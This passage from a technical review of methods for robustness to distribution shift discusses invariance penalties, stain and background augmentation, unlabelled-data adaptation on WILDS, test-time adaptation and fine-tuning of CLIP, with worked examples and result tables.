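| ERM, fully tuned | 74.0% | 66.4% | 83.2% | 72.7% |
| ERM, usual baseline | 65.2% | 54.9% | 79.8% | 66.9% |
| VREx | 67.2% | 62.8% | 78.5% | 59.6% |
| IRM | 43.6% | 49.5% | 70.9% | 58.0% |

Neither penalty improved on fully tuned ERM, which beat VREx in every column. With the older ResNet34 network, VREx did beat the usual baseline in both countries, by eight points in Sweden, so a paper that compared it only with that baseline could have reported a success. Replacing ResNet34 with the newer ConvNeXt raised ERM's AUC by nine points in Egypt and six in Sweden.

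However, the comparison may be unfair to IRM. With ResNet34, IRM did worse than guessing, and Vo and colleagues think it failed to fit even its training data, so a more thorough search might have found better settings. They also give no margins of error. They recommend collecting training data from more countries and using ERM.

### More domains

The three methods have not done better on the WILDS datasets with many training domains, although the theory of IRM gives a reason to expect it. On Py150, whose training set covers more than 5,300 code repositories, all three scored two to four points below ERM. Koh and colleagues hoped that future methods would exploit the many domains in WILDS.

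Small batches may be part of the problem. CORAL and IRM compare domains within a single batch, and by default Koh and colleagues used eight examples from each domain. A batch of 32 therefore covers only four domains, and eight examples give a very rough estimate of how hundreds of features vary together.

More domains also help ERM. Once enough of the training images come from hospitals where colour is unreliable, ERM produces a model that relies on shape rather than colour, even without a penalty. Data from more hospitals therefore helps whichever method a developer uses.

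### Retraining only the last layer

Some methods keep the features that ERM learns and change only how the model uses them. A network that relies on colour may also have learned to recognise cell shape but given it too little weight. Last-layer retraining keeps the rest of the network fixed and fits a new final classifier on a separate, smaller dataset, often with equal numbers of examples from each group.

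Among 1,000 images from hospital A, about 485 are tumours with a dark stain and 485 are normal tissue with a light one. Only about 15 are tumours with a light stain, and another 15 are normal tissue with a dark one. Taking 15 from each group gives a balanced set of 60 images, in which colour is unrelated to the label. A classifier fitted to enough balanced data puts no weight on colour and the correct weight of 2.2 on shape, and accuracy at the new hospital rises from 50% to 90%. The balanced set can be small because the classifier has few weights to fit.

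This works only if the network has learned the useful feature and someone has labelled the spurious one. It therefore mainly helps with subpopulation shift. If none of the training hospitals used a particular stain, the training data contain no group with that stain to balance.

The groups may not need to be exactly equal in size. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated the accuracy of an ideal linear classifier for more than 100,000 different mixtures of four groups. Exact balance gave an average accuracy of 92.1% across the groups, but a tenth of the mixtures reached at least 91.8%, and some of those were far from balanced. They also derived which group to add examples from next for the largest gain, which is not always the smallest group. This could spare a developer from having to find many more examples of a rare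 group.

### Newer ways of learning invariant features

Research on invariant features has continued, and some scores on Camelyon17 are now much higher. These results do not overturn the 2021 conclusion, because they cover few datasets and it is unclear whether the domain labels caused the gains.

*Learning domain-invariant features through channel-level sparsification for Out-Of Distribution Generalization* (Pei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called Hierarchical Causal Dropout. For each image, a small extra network assigns every feature channel a number between 0 and 1 and multiplies the channel by it, so a number near 0 switches the channel off. One penalty keeps most of these numbers low. Another uses the domain labels to reduce the information about the image's source in the remaining features, while a third term preserves information about the class. The method also swaps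 the average and spread of features between images to imitate a change of style, and trains the network to produce similar features before and after the swap.

They combined these features with four training objectives, including IRM, Group DRO and VREx, and did the same with features from ERM and an earlier method, Bonsai.

| Source of the features | Camelyon17 | iWildCam |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.6–76.1% | 28.5–28.8% |
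| Bonsai | 64.8–76.4% | 25.8–27.6% |
| Hierarchical Causal Dropout | 84.3–86.6% | 31.1–33.1% |

The gain on Camelyon17 is much larger than the variation between runs, and the best result is 16 points above the original ERM score for the same type of network. But with the new features, the choice of objective changed accuracy by only about two points, so IRM and its relatives contributed little. Style swapping is a form of data augmentation, and varying the stain colour is already known to help on this dataset. Pei and colleagues do not report how much of the gain remains without style swapping. Evidence Field, the small network that measures colour relative to the rest of the patch, reached 86.8% at the same hospital.

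On iWildCam the progress is doubtful. The table has no result for ERM on its own, and all its baselines score below the 31.0 that Koh and colleagues obtained with ERM in 2021. The best new score, 33.1, is about the same as CORAL's 32.8 from that year. However, the new method had a disadvantage, because its network started from random weights, while the 2021 networks had been pretrained on everyday photographs.

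*HypCBC* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and colleagues, 2026) also seeks invariant features, but without domain labels. It keeps a large pretrained network fixed and trains two small branches on its features. The main branch describes each image with 128 numbers and the other with only two. Two numbers leave little room for details of the hospital or scanner, so training the main branch to agree with the two-number branch discourages it from relying on such details. Across three medical benchmarks, including Camelyon17-WILDS, the method raised AUC by an average of 2.1 points over the best comparable methods.

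## Data augmentation and unlabelled data from new sites

Comparing the training domains can reveal only the differences among them. A model trained on images from three hospitals learns from three sets of stain colours, but the next hospital may have a fourth. Developers can add the missing variation by artificially altering the training images or by collecting unlabelled images from the site where the model will be used.

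### Stain colour jitter

Data augmentation alters each training image at random but keeps its label. If the alteration changes a spurious feature, that feature stops predicting the label. In the earlier example of cell shape and stain colour, completely randomising the colour makes it predict the label correctly only half the time, so ERM gives it zero weight and relies on shape. Accuracy falls from 97% to 90% at the training hospitals but rises from 50% to 90% at the new one.

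Stain colour jitter applies this idea to tissue slides. Tellez, Litjens and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the effects of data augmentation and stain color normalization*, describe three steps, given here with the formulas that Gao and colleagues used:

1. Convert each pixel's red, green and blue intensities $x$ into amounts of dye, $S = -\log(x)\,M^{-1}$. The fixed matrix $M$ records how strongly each dye absorbs each colour of light.
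2. Change the amounts at random, $S' = \alpha S + \beta$, with $\alpha$ between $1-\sigma$ and $1+\sigma$ and $\beta$ between $-\sigma$ and $\sigma$.
3. Convert back to colours, $x' = \exp(-S'M)$.

The logarithm is there because each extra layer of dye lets through a fixed share of the remaining light. Suppose the dye in a nucleus lets through 25% of red light. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and no shift $\beta$, the altered nucleus lets through between 22% and 29%, and its shape and size stay the same.

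Tellez and colleagues trained networks on slides from one Dutch hospital and tested them on images from other laboratories in four tasks, including tumour detection on the Camelyon17 slides. They concluded that developers should always use some form of stain colour augmentation. They also tested the opposite approach, normalisation, which recolours every image in training and in use to match a template. Normalisation can produce colours that differ from the template.

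Gao and colleagues trained the usual network on Camelyon17-WILDS 20 times with stain jitter and 20 times without. Stain jitter raised average accuracy at the test hospital from 65.2% to 90.5%, while the best of the other methods they tried reached 75.3%. Accuracy also depended much less on the random seed. The standard deviation between runs, calculated from their standard errors, fell from about 12 points to about 4.

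### Moving animals to other backgrounds

On iWildCam, the nuisance is the background, so Gao and colleagues replaced it using the roughly 48,000 of the 130,000 training photographs that show no animal. They cut out each animal along an outline drawn by existing software, then pasted it onto a random empty photograph from a training camera that had recorded the same species. An elephant can therefore appear against another patch of savannah but not in a Guatemalan forest, so the model can still use habitat as a clue.

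| Training | Camelyon17, accuracy | iWildCam, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 65.2% | 30.2 |
| RandAugment (random choices from a standard list of alterations) | 75.3% | 33.3 |
| MixUp (blends two images and their labels) | 69.4% | 28.9 |
| CutMix (pastes a rectangle from one image into another) | 60.9% | 28.4 |
| LISA (mixes images of the same class from different domains) | 73.6% | 29.6 |
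| Stain jitter, or pasting animals onto suitable backgrounds | 90.5% | 36.5 |

The improvement on iWildCam is smaller, and part of it comes from the model improving overall. The score on familiar cameras also rose, from 46.5 to 50.2, so the gap between familiar and new cameras narrowed only from 16.3 to 13.7 points.

### Randomising too little or too much

Generic augmentations such as flips and rotations vary features that differ from image to image but not from domain to domain. Animals face left about as often at one camera as at another, so flipping the photographs doesn't make the cameras' backgrounds more varied. In Gao and colleagues' linear model, with unlimited images from each hospital, generic augmentation doesn't change the learned model, so the lower bound on its extra error at new hospitals, which comes from the finite-domain effect, stays the same.

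Randomising everything that differs between domains causes a different problem. The expected extra error is then

$$\tau^2\,\lVert b\rVert^2\,\frac{\gamma^2}{1+\gamma^2}$$

This is the earlier bound without the factor $(1 - D/p_{\text{dom}})$, so adding hospitals does not reduce it. The model has lost the robust attributes, such as habitat, along with the spurious ones.

Targeted augmentation randomises only the spurious attributes, which in the paper's simulations leaves 5 attributes to learn instead of 505. Once the number of training hospitals, $D$, is large enough, an upper bound on the extra error shrinks roughly as $\log D / D$.

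The experiments mostly agree with this theory. When Gao and colleagues pasted animals onto any empty background, including ones from cameras that had never recorded the species, the iWildCam score was 34.7 instead of 36.5. The difference was larger in a dataset of bird calls, where the domains are microphones. Pasting calls onto recordings from the same region gave a macro F1 of 37.8, compared with 33.7 for recordings from any region. Insects and weather in the background indicate the region, and therefore which birds to expect.

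RandAugment did better on the tumour data than the theory would suggest for a generic method, probably because some of its alterations change colour, which is the nuisance feature in that data. Real datasets are also finite, and in simulations with few images even generic augmentation reduced the error by discouraging the model from memorising individual examples.

### Knowing the nuisance in advance

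One weakness of targeted augmentation is that somebody must know what to randomise. Tellez and colleagues state formally that the altered training images must cover the range of colours at the new laboratory. Earlier research had identified staining as the main difference between the Camelyon17 hospitals, so the 90.5% result shows how well the method handles a known shift. Stain jitter would presumably have helped little if, for example, a new scanner had blurred fine detail.

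Software might supply the missing knowledge. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) describes ModelAuditor, an agent that runs on the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It prompts the user to say where the medical model will be used. Two sub-agents then debate which simulated shifts to try from a catalogue of 22, including changes in brightness, blur and image compression. The agent applies the chosen shifts to a sample of the user's images, reports where performance drops and recommends augmentations for retraining. An audit takes five to ten minutes and costs about half a dollar.

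In one audit, the user planned to use a melanoma classifier on smartphone photographs from rural clinics. The agent found that modest changes in brightness lowered sensitivity from 59% to 47%. It then told the user that the model would miss one in three melanomas, although a sensitivity of 47% means missing more than half.

Kuhn and Buettner retrained four networks using the agent's recommendations and compared the results with those from AutoAugment, a fixed set of alterations developed on everyday photographs. They trained the skin models on images taken in Vienna and tested them on images from a practice in Australia.

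| Network | Tumour, none | Tumour, AutoAugment | Tumour, agent | Skin, none | Skin, AutoAugment | Skin, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 87.1% | 91.8% | 95.3% | 78.7% | 74.8% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 93.5% | 94.9% | 76.1% | 77.6% | 81.0% |
| VGG-19 | 95.2% | 96.2% | 96.3% | 79.0% | 71.2% | 80.3% |
| Vision transformer | 73.8% | 86.4% | 88.4% | 80.1% | 68.5% | 80.2% |

The tumour columns give balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) at the Camelyon17 test hospital, and the skin columns give AUC. AutoAugment made three of the four networks worse on the skin images, so a poor choice of augmentation can do harm. The agent's choices never did worse than no augmentation, but each gain on the skin images is less than two standard errors, with three runs per network. On chest X-rays, the agent's choices beat AutoAugment by less than a point.

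These results do not answer the objection. Someone had to write the catalogue, the user has to describe the conditions of use, and differences in staining between hospitals were well documented long before the experiment. The agent is useful because it makes existing knowledge available to developers who know little about pathology. Testing its foresight would require a shift that nobody had described before the language model was trained. Kuhn and Buettner accept that no catalogue of simulated shifts can be exhaustive and recommend monitoring models after deployment.

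### Domain-adversarial training

Unlabelled images from the new hospital show the effects of its actual stain and scanner, even if nobody anticipated them. They are also easy to collect, because hospitals accumulate slides in their normal work.

Domain-adversarial training uses such images to make the features from both hospitals alike, as CORAL does. But CORAL compares only means and covariances, whereas this method trains a second classifier to find any difference it can. The network has three parts: $\Phi$ computes the features, $w$ predicts the label from them, and $v$ predicts which hospital the image came from. Each training step goes as follows:

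1. Draw labelled images from the training hospitals and unlabelled ones from the new hospital.
2. Compute the label loss on the labelled images and the domain loss on all of them.
3. Update $w$ to lower the label loss and $v$ to lower the domain loss.
4. Update $\Phi$ to lower the label loss and raise the domain loss.

Together, these updates look for a solution to

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\;\max_{v}\;\; L_{\text{label}}(w \circ \Phi) - \lambda\,L_{\text{domain}}(v \circ \Phi)$$

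If $v$ does no better than guessing, the features contain no information about the hospital that $v$ can use. This reduces the distance $d$ in Ben-David and colleagues' bound but, like any form of feature matching, can raise the joint error $J$.

### Pseudo-labelling

Pseudo-labelling treats a model's own predictions as labels:

1. Train a model on the labelled images.
2. Use it to predict labels for the unlabelled images.
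3. Keep the predictions above a confidence threshold, such as 95%.
4. Train on the real and predicted labels together, and return to step 2.

This can work when the first model is mostly right on the new images, but it can also reinforce a mistake. In the earlier example of purple dye, normal patches at the training hospitals averaged a score of 40 and tumour patches 60, with a standard deviation of 10. A well-calibrated model assigns at least 95% probability to its label for patches that score above 65 or below 35. At the new hospital, weaker dye lowers the averages to 25 and 45. About 2% of the tumour patches there are then confidently labelled correctly, while 16% are confidently labelled "normal". The resulting labels fit the old cut-off of 50 perfectly, although the best cut-off there is now 35.

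FixMatch and Noisy Student add data augmentation to pseudo-labelling. FixMatch takes the pseudo-label from a lightly altered version of an image and trains the model to predict that label for a heavily altered version. It makes new pseudo-labels for every batch, from the start of training. Noisy Student trains a "teacher" model to completion before using it to label the images. A "student" model then trains on heavily altered images with real and predicted labels, and becomes the next teacher.

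### Self-supervised pretraining

Self-supervised pretraining starts without any labels, even predicted ones. The network first learns a task whose answers come from the data themselves. For text, the usual task is to fill in randomly hidden words. The developer then fine-tunes the network on the labelled examples.

SwAV, a method of this kind for images, makes several randomly altered versions of an image and assigns each version to a cluster according to its features. The network then learns to predict one version's cluster from another version's features. If the alterations include colour changes, the network has to find features that colour doesn't affect. It learns these features partly from the new hospital's images, so it doesn't depend on a first model's mistaken labels.

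### Unlabelled data in WILDS

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, tested these methods on real shifts. Their update, WILDS 2.0, added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the ten datasets. The additions range from about 59,000 wheat photographs to 5 million molecules. They left out Py150, because code completion data always come with labels, and RxRx1, because unlabelled data of that kind are not usually available.

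Each experiment used unlabelled data from the test domains when it was available. The iWildCam and CivilComments experiments used extra unlabelled data from other domains instead. The table gives out-of-distribution scores on the official metrics. "Pretraining" means SwAV for images and filling in hidden words for text.

| Dataset | ERM | Domain-adversarial | Pseudo-labelling | FixMatch | Noisy Student | Pretraining |
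|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 32.2 | 31.9 | 30.3 | 31.0 | 32.1 | 29.0 |
| Camelyon17 | 82.0 | 68.4 | 67.7 | 71.0 | 86.7 | 91.4 |
| FMoW | 34.8 | 34.6 | 33.7 | 32.1 | 37.8 | 36.3 |
| PovertyMap | 0.49 | 0.33 | – | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| GlobalWheat | 50.5 | – | 42.7 | – | 49.3 | – |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 28.3 | 20.4 | 19.7 | – | 27.5 | – |
| CivilComments | 66.6 | – | 66.9 | – | – | 65.7 |
| Amazon | 54.2 | 53.3 | 52.3 | – | – | 53.9 |

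Unlabelled data clearly helped only on Camelyon17 and FMoW, and only with Noisy Student and SwAV. The ERM column is a strong baseline because it includes augmentation for the satellite, wildlife and tissue images. On Camelyon17, augmentation alone raised ERM's accuracy from 70.8% to 82.0%.

SwAV's accuracy of 91.4% at the test hospital nearly equals its 92.3% at the training hospitals. But stain jitter reached 90.5% in Gao and colleagues' experiments without any unlabelled images. For this shift, knowing that stain colour varies between hospitals helped about as much as 600,000 unlabelled patches from the test hospital. SwAV would have the advantage where nobody knows which irrelevant feature varies between sites, although it too relies on image alterations that a person chose.

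Domain-adversarial training scored almost 14 points lower than ERM on Camelyon17. Different class proportions may be part of the reason. Half of the labelled patches show tumour, but nobody can balance unlabelled patches by class, and most tissue on real slides is healthy. Matching features between sets with such different proportions forces errors, as in the earlier example with 50% and 10% tumour.

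FixMatch's poor results on WILDS especially surprised Sagawa and colleagues, because it had done very well in their test on a standard benchmark that shifts from photographs to sketches. All the methods except CORAL beat ERM on that benchmark, so programming errors are unlikely to explain the poor results on WILDS. The researchers suggest that updating the pseudo-labels in every batch may do harm, because the earliest ones come from a model that has barely begun to learn. Noisy Student avoids this by generating pseudo-labels only after the teacher model has finished training.

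Most of the other datasets lack good augmentations. Cropping a wheat photograph can remove heads the model is supposed to find, and molecules and text had no well-developed augmentations. Pseudo-labelling also doesn't apply directly to PovertyMap, because its labels are numbers and there is no class to be confident about. Augmentation helped on iWildCam, but the unlabelled photographs came from neither the training cameras nor the test cameras, so the methods could not adapt to the test cameras directly.

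Sagawa and colleagues had the true labels of the "unlabelled" images for two of the image datasets. Training on those labels raised the score to 58.7 on FMoW, compared with 37.8 for the best method without them, and to 44.0 on iWildCam, compared with 32.2 for ERM. A developer who can afford to label some of the new images should therefore probably do so, as the researchers who retrained mammography models on local data did.

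### Adapting to a new scanner in Norway

Labels can be slow to arrive. In breast screening, a clinic may wait years to learn which women had a cancer that nobody spotted, and it cannot leave a new scanner idle until then. In 2025, researchers reported testing adaptation without labels on nearly 3 million mammograms from Norway's screening programme. They trained a classifier on images from Siemens machines and adapted it to those from GE machines.

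| Method | AUC on GE images |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 62% |
| Histogram matching | 84% |
| Matching features with a statistical distance | 87% |

The AUC fell by 34 points from 96% when the scanner changed. Histogram matching, which needs no further training, recovered 22 of those points, although it had failed in South Australia with only 16 reference images. Differences in brightness and contrast therefore probably caused much of the loss, as in the British and Portuguese mass-detection experiment.

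Matching the features recovered another three points, leaving nine points of the loss. The method penalises a statistical distance between the two sets of features, and it did about as well as a form of domain-adversarial training that also takes the predicted class into account. Feature matching may have worked better here than on WILDS because both makes of scanner served the same programme, so cancer was probably about equally common in the two sets of images.

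### Choosing when to stop training

Developers can also use pseudo-labels to help choose between models, rather than to train them. *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* uses them this way on Camelyon17, to decide when to stop fine-tuning.

The method trains a separate model on about 34,000 held-out patches from the training hospitals and uses it to predict labels for about 42,000 unlabelled patches from the test hospital. It then picks the version of the main network whose predictions best fit those labels. The labels are "soft", so a patch with a 70% chance of tumour is labelled 0.7 rather than rounded to 1. Rounding would favour overconfident versions of the network.

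| Choice of version | Passes through the training data, three runs | Average log loss at the test hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Best at the training hospitals | 8, 18, 21 | 2.09 |
| Best fit to pseudo-labels | 1, 2, 13 | 0.82 |
| Best possible, using the true labels | 1, 5, 2 | 0.43 |

Pseudo-labels led to a better choice of version in all three runs, but the chosen versions' average log loss was still above 0.69, the log loss from always predicting 50%. The paper's theory assumes pure covariate shift and a simpler kind of model, so it does not cover this experiment.

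### Adapting a model while it is in use

Test-time adaptation changes a trained model as new images arrive, without labels and usually without the original training data. One simple form uses batch normalisation, a step inside many networks that rescales each feature $h$:

$$\text{output} = s\,\frac{h - m}{\sqrt{v}} + t$$

During training, $m$ and $v$ are the feature's mean and variance in the current batch of images, and the network learns $s$ and $t$. After training, the network normally uses fixed values of $m$ and $v$ from training. Adaptation replaces them with the feature's mean and variance in the new hospital's images.

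In the purple-dye example, suppose the model predicts a tumour when the rescaled score is above zero. Its cut-off is then the mean score, which is 50 at the training hospitals. At the new hospital, the mean is 35, which is where the cut-off should be. But the mean also depends on the proportion of patches that show tumour.

| New images | Accuracy with the stored mean | Accuracy with the new mean |
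|---|---|---|
| Weaker dye, 50% tumour | 65% | 84% |
| Same dye, 10% tumour | 84% | 62% |
| Same dye, no tumour | 84% | 50% |

The last row could be a slide from a healthy patient. The stain has not changed and the model needed no correction, but adaptation moves the cut-off to the middle of the normal patches and flags half of them as tumour. A hospital that processes one slide at a time would often have this problem. Averaging over many patients makes the mean steadier but does not correct for a difference in tumour prevalence.

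Another form of test-time adaptation lowers the entropy of the predictions, a measure of their uncertainty. For a predicted probability $p$, the entropy is

$$H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

It is 0.69 when $p$ is 50% and 0.06 when $p$ is 99%. A common version updates only $s$ and $t$, in small steps that reduce the average entropy on each batch. If $z$ is the log-odds of the prediction, the slope of the entropy is

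$$\frac{dH}{dz} = -z\,p\,(1-p)$$

Raising a positive $z$ or lowering a negative one therefore reduces the entropy, so minimising entropy on an image pushes the model towards the answer it already gives. This helps when the two classes form separate groups with few images between them. A cut-off that runs through one group produces many uncertain predictions, and moving it into the gap removes them.

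The purple-dye scores have no such gap. At the new hospital, most patches score below the old cut-off of 50, so together they push the model towards "normal". The cut-off rises, although it should fall to 35. If the process continues, the model eventually labels every patch normal. Its accuracy drops from 65% to 50% while its average confidence approaches 100%.

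## Large pretrained models and fine-tuning

Developers can start with a network pretrained on millions of images and fine-tune it on their own labelled data. Pretrained networks have some of the best scores on WILDS datasets, but fine-tuning can remove much of their advantage. Networks pretrained for pathology also still strongly encode which hospital an image came from.

### Why pretraining may help

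A network that starts from random weights learns all its features from the training hospitals' images, so it learns whatever separates tumour from normal tissue at those hospitals. A pretrained network starts with features learned from a much more varied set of images. Many of these features had to work across different cameras, lighting and colours, so they are probably less tied to any one hospital.

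Pretraining doesn't remove spurious features, and a model trained with ERM can still rely more on stain colour than on cell shape. But pretraining may make shape easier to recognise, and such a model relies on shape once shape is the more reliable predictor.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million images and captions from the internet. One part of it turns an image into a list of numbers, and another part does the same for a text. Each training step takes $n$ images with their captions and computes a similarity $s_{ij}$ between image $i$ and caption $j$. The loss is

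$$L = -\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right]$$

The first term is small when an image is more similar to its own caption than to the other captions, and the second is small when a caption is more similar to its own image than to the other images. After this training, CLIP can classify images without any labelled examples, which is called zero-shot classification. It compares an image with one text for each class, such as "a photo of a zebra", and picks the class whose text is most similar to the image.

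### Effective robustness

A pretrained model may have a higher OOD score simply because it is better at everything. Among ordinary models, those with higher ID accuracy usually have higher OOD accuracy too. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore define effective robustness as the OOD accuracy a model has beyond what its ID accuracy predicts:

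$$\rho(f) = A_{\text{OOD}}(f) - \beta\left(A_{\text{ID}}(f)\right)$$

Here $\beta$ is a curve fitted to ordinary models that gives their typical OOD accuracy at each ID accuracy. Suppose ordinary models with 80% ID accuracy typically have 60% OOD accuracy, and those with 90% typically have 75%. A model with 80% ID accuracy and 70% OOD accuracy then has an effective robustness of 10 points. A model with 90% ID accuracy and 75% OOD accuracy has an effective robustness of zero, even though it is more accurate on both ID and OOD data.

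Comparing two models with nearly the same ID score gives a rough version of this measure. On iWildCam, Koh and colleagues' ResNet-50 had a macro F1 of 47.0 on familiar cameras and 31.0 on new ones. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) lists results for a CLIP network fine-tuned on the same data, which scored 47.2 and 35.6. CLIP's score is 4.6 points higher on new cameras, although the two models are nearly equal on familiar ones.

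On FMoW, the same kind of CLIP network beat the original baseline by about nine points on the training years (68.6% against 59.7%) and by about eight points in the worst region in later years (40.2% against 32.3%). The improvement is useful, but it could come entirely from higher accuracy overall rather than greater robustness to the shift. Distinguishing the two would require knowing how ordinary models' worst-region accuracy in later years rises with their accuracy on the training years.

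Fine-tuning can raise ID accuracy without raising OOD accuracy. ImageNet is a standard test with 1,000 kinds of object, and its shifted versions include sketches, artworks and unusually hard photographs. Zero-shot CLIP scored 68.3% on ImageNet and averaged 59.5% on four shifted versions. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, it scored 81.3% on ImageNet and averaged 59.1% on the shifted versions. CLIP therefore lost effective robustness, because an ordinary model that gained 13 points on ImageNet would be expected to improve on the shifted versions too.

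### Feature distortion

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) explain how this loss can arise in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. A developer usually replaces the pretrained network's output layer with a new one that starts from random weights. Full fine-tuning then updates the whole network at once, while linear probing trains only the new output layer and leaves the pretrained features unchanged.

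A small example shows the difference. Suppose the label is a number that depends on two signs of disease, $y = x_1 + x_2$, and the second sign never occurs at the training hospitals, so $x_2 = 0$ in every training image. The pretrained network computes a single feature, which the output layer multiplies by a weight $v$:

$$\hat y = v\,(b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2)$$

Pretraining has set $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, the correct values. Linear probing then gives $v = 1$, which makes the model correct at every hospital.

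Full fine-tuning changes $b_1$ as well as $v$. It cannot change $b_2$, because the gradient for $b_2$ is proportional to $x_2$, which is always zero. If the steps are very small, $v^2 - b_1^2$ keeps its starting value, and training ends when $v b_1 = 1$. These two conditions determine the final values of $v$ and $b_1$.

| Starting $v$ | Final $v$ | Final $b_1$ | Weight on first sign, $v b_1$ | Weight on second sign, $v b_2$ |
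|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.82 | 0.55 | 1 | 1.82 |

All three models predict perfectly at the training hospitals. But unless the output layer starts at the correct value, the model gives the second sign the wrong weight at hospitals where that sign occurs. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. Training changes the features in the directions that the training data cover but not in other directions, so the features are no longer consistent with each other.

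They prove a general version for networks with two linear layers. The OOD error of full fine-tuning has a lower bound that depends on how far the starting output layer $v_0$ is from the ideal one $v_\star$, which they measure by

$$\varphi^2 = \left|(v_0 \cdot v_\star)^2 - (v_\star \cdot v_\star)^2\right|$$

The bound holds throughout training, so stopping early does not avoid the problem. Linear probing has no OOD error when the pretrained features are perfect, but when they are imperfect it does worse than fine-tuning on in-distribution data because it cannot improve them.

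The theory suggests training the output layer first and then fine-tuning the whole network. Once the output layer fits the pretrained features, fine-tuning should change those features less.

### Training the output layer first

Kumar and colleagues compared the three procedures on ten distribution shifts, using networks pretrained in several ways, including CLIP. The FMoW column uses their own split, with training images from North America and test images from Africa and Europe, so its scores are not comparable with WILDS scores. For DomainNet, they trained the networks on sketches and tested them on photographs, clip art and paintings. CIFAR-10.1 was designed to closely resemble the dataset the networks were trained on.

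| Accuracy | ID, average | OOD, average | DomainNet, OOD | FMoW, ID | FMoW, OOD | CIFAR-10.1, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% | 55.5% | 56.5% | 32.0% | 92.3% |
| Output layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% | 79.7% | 49.1% | 36.6% | 82.7% |
| Output layer first, then everything | 85.7% | 68.9% | 80.7% | 51.8% | 36.8% | 93.5% |

Full fine-tuning was two points more accurate than linear probing on familiar data but seven points less accurate on shifted data. Linear probing did better on eight of the ten shifts. The exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and another test set that closely resembles the training data. Training the output layer first and then fine-tuning the whole model gave the best average accuracy on both kinds of data, and it takes little extra time because the first stage is quick. On FMoW, however, this two-stage method was almost five points less accurate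 than full fine-tuning in North America.

The results also support the proposed mechanism, though less clearly than the averages do. Even when Kumar and colleagues used OOD labels to choose when to stop training, full fine-tuning averaged only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing chosen in the same way. On a dataset of animal photographs, training the output layer before fine-tuning the whole network changed the features about 20 times less than full fine-tuning alone did. But full fine-tuning changed the features of unfamiliar images almost as much as those of familiar ones (0.0167 and 0.0188 on their scale). In the linear theory, the unfamiliar directions would not change at all, so real networks follow the theory only loosely.

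A comparison across papers also suggests that the starting output layer matters. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned a medium-sized CLIP network, ViT-B/16, to 81.7% accuracy on ImageNet, but it averaged 48% on the same four shifted versions. The fine-tuned ViT-B/16 that Morelli and colleagues list had almost the same ImageNet accuracy, 81.3%, but averaged 59%. Recipes for fine-tuning CLIP commonly initialize the output layer from the class names, as in zero-shot classification, instead of at random. That could explain much of the 11-point difference, although other training settings differed too.

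### Staying close to the pretrained network

Even with a good starting layer, fine-tuning changes a network considerably. Morelli and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each image with a few active features from a large dictionary. After ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet, only 19% of the original CLIP network's active features were still active. Several methods try to preserve more of these features.

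FLYP ("fine-tune like you pretrain") fine-tunes CLIP with the same loss used to pretrain it. It turns each label into a caption, such as "a photo of a zebra", and trains both the image encoder and the text encoder to match images with their captions.

WiSE-FT averages the weights of the network before and after fine-tuning:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{pretrained}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

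Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives the original network, and 1 gives the fine-tuned one. The result is a single network, so it takes no longer to run than either.

A third approach adds a penalty to the training loss. The simplest penalty is $\lambda\,\lVert r_{\text{fine-tuned}} - r_{\text{pretrained}}\rVert^2$, where $r$ is the network's list of features for an image. Morelli and colleagues' method, SAE-FT, lets features from the dictionary become stronger or weaker but penalises activating any that were inactive in the pretrained network. It kept 78% of the original features on ImageNet, compared with 67% for the simple penalty and 43% for WiSE-FT.

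The next table gives results for CLIP ViT-B/16 on two WILDS datasets. The iWildCam scores are macro F1. The FMoW scores are average accuracy on the training years and worst-region accuracy on later years.

| Method | iWildCam, ID | FMoW, ID | iWildCam, OOD | FMoW, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 8.7 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 18.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 47.2 | 68.6 | 35.6 | 40.2 |
| FLYP | 48.5 | 68.6 | 36.6 | 40.1 |
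| WiSE-FT, equal weights | 38.6 | 61.5 | 30.8 | 40.3 |
| WiSE-FT, tuned $\alpha$ | 44.8 | 69.2 | 33.1 | 42.1 |
| Simple penalty | 48.1 | 69.2 | 34.7 | 42.8 |
| SAE-FT | 49.6 | 69.2 | 38.1 | 42.8 |

FLYP's one-point gain on iWildCam is too small to be meaningful, since SAE-FT's score there had a standard deviation of 1.6 points over three runs. FLYP made no difference on FMoW. The simple and elaborate penalties both gained 2.6 points there, which is more convincing because the variation between runs was only about half a point.

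Averaging the weights of the pretrained and fine-tuned networks helps when the pretrained network already does the task well. On ImageNet, this method, called WiSE-FT, raised average accuracy on shifted versions of the dataset from 59.1% to 64.4% and slightly improved accuracy on ImageNet itself. On iWildCam, it lowered scores both with and without distribution shift. Zero-shot CLIP recognises common objects well but scores only 11.0 on animals photographed by new wildlife cameras, so moving the weights back towards it mostly undoes useful learning from fine-tuning.

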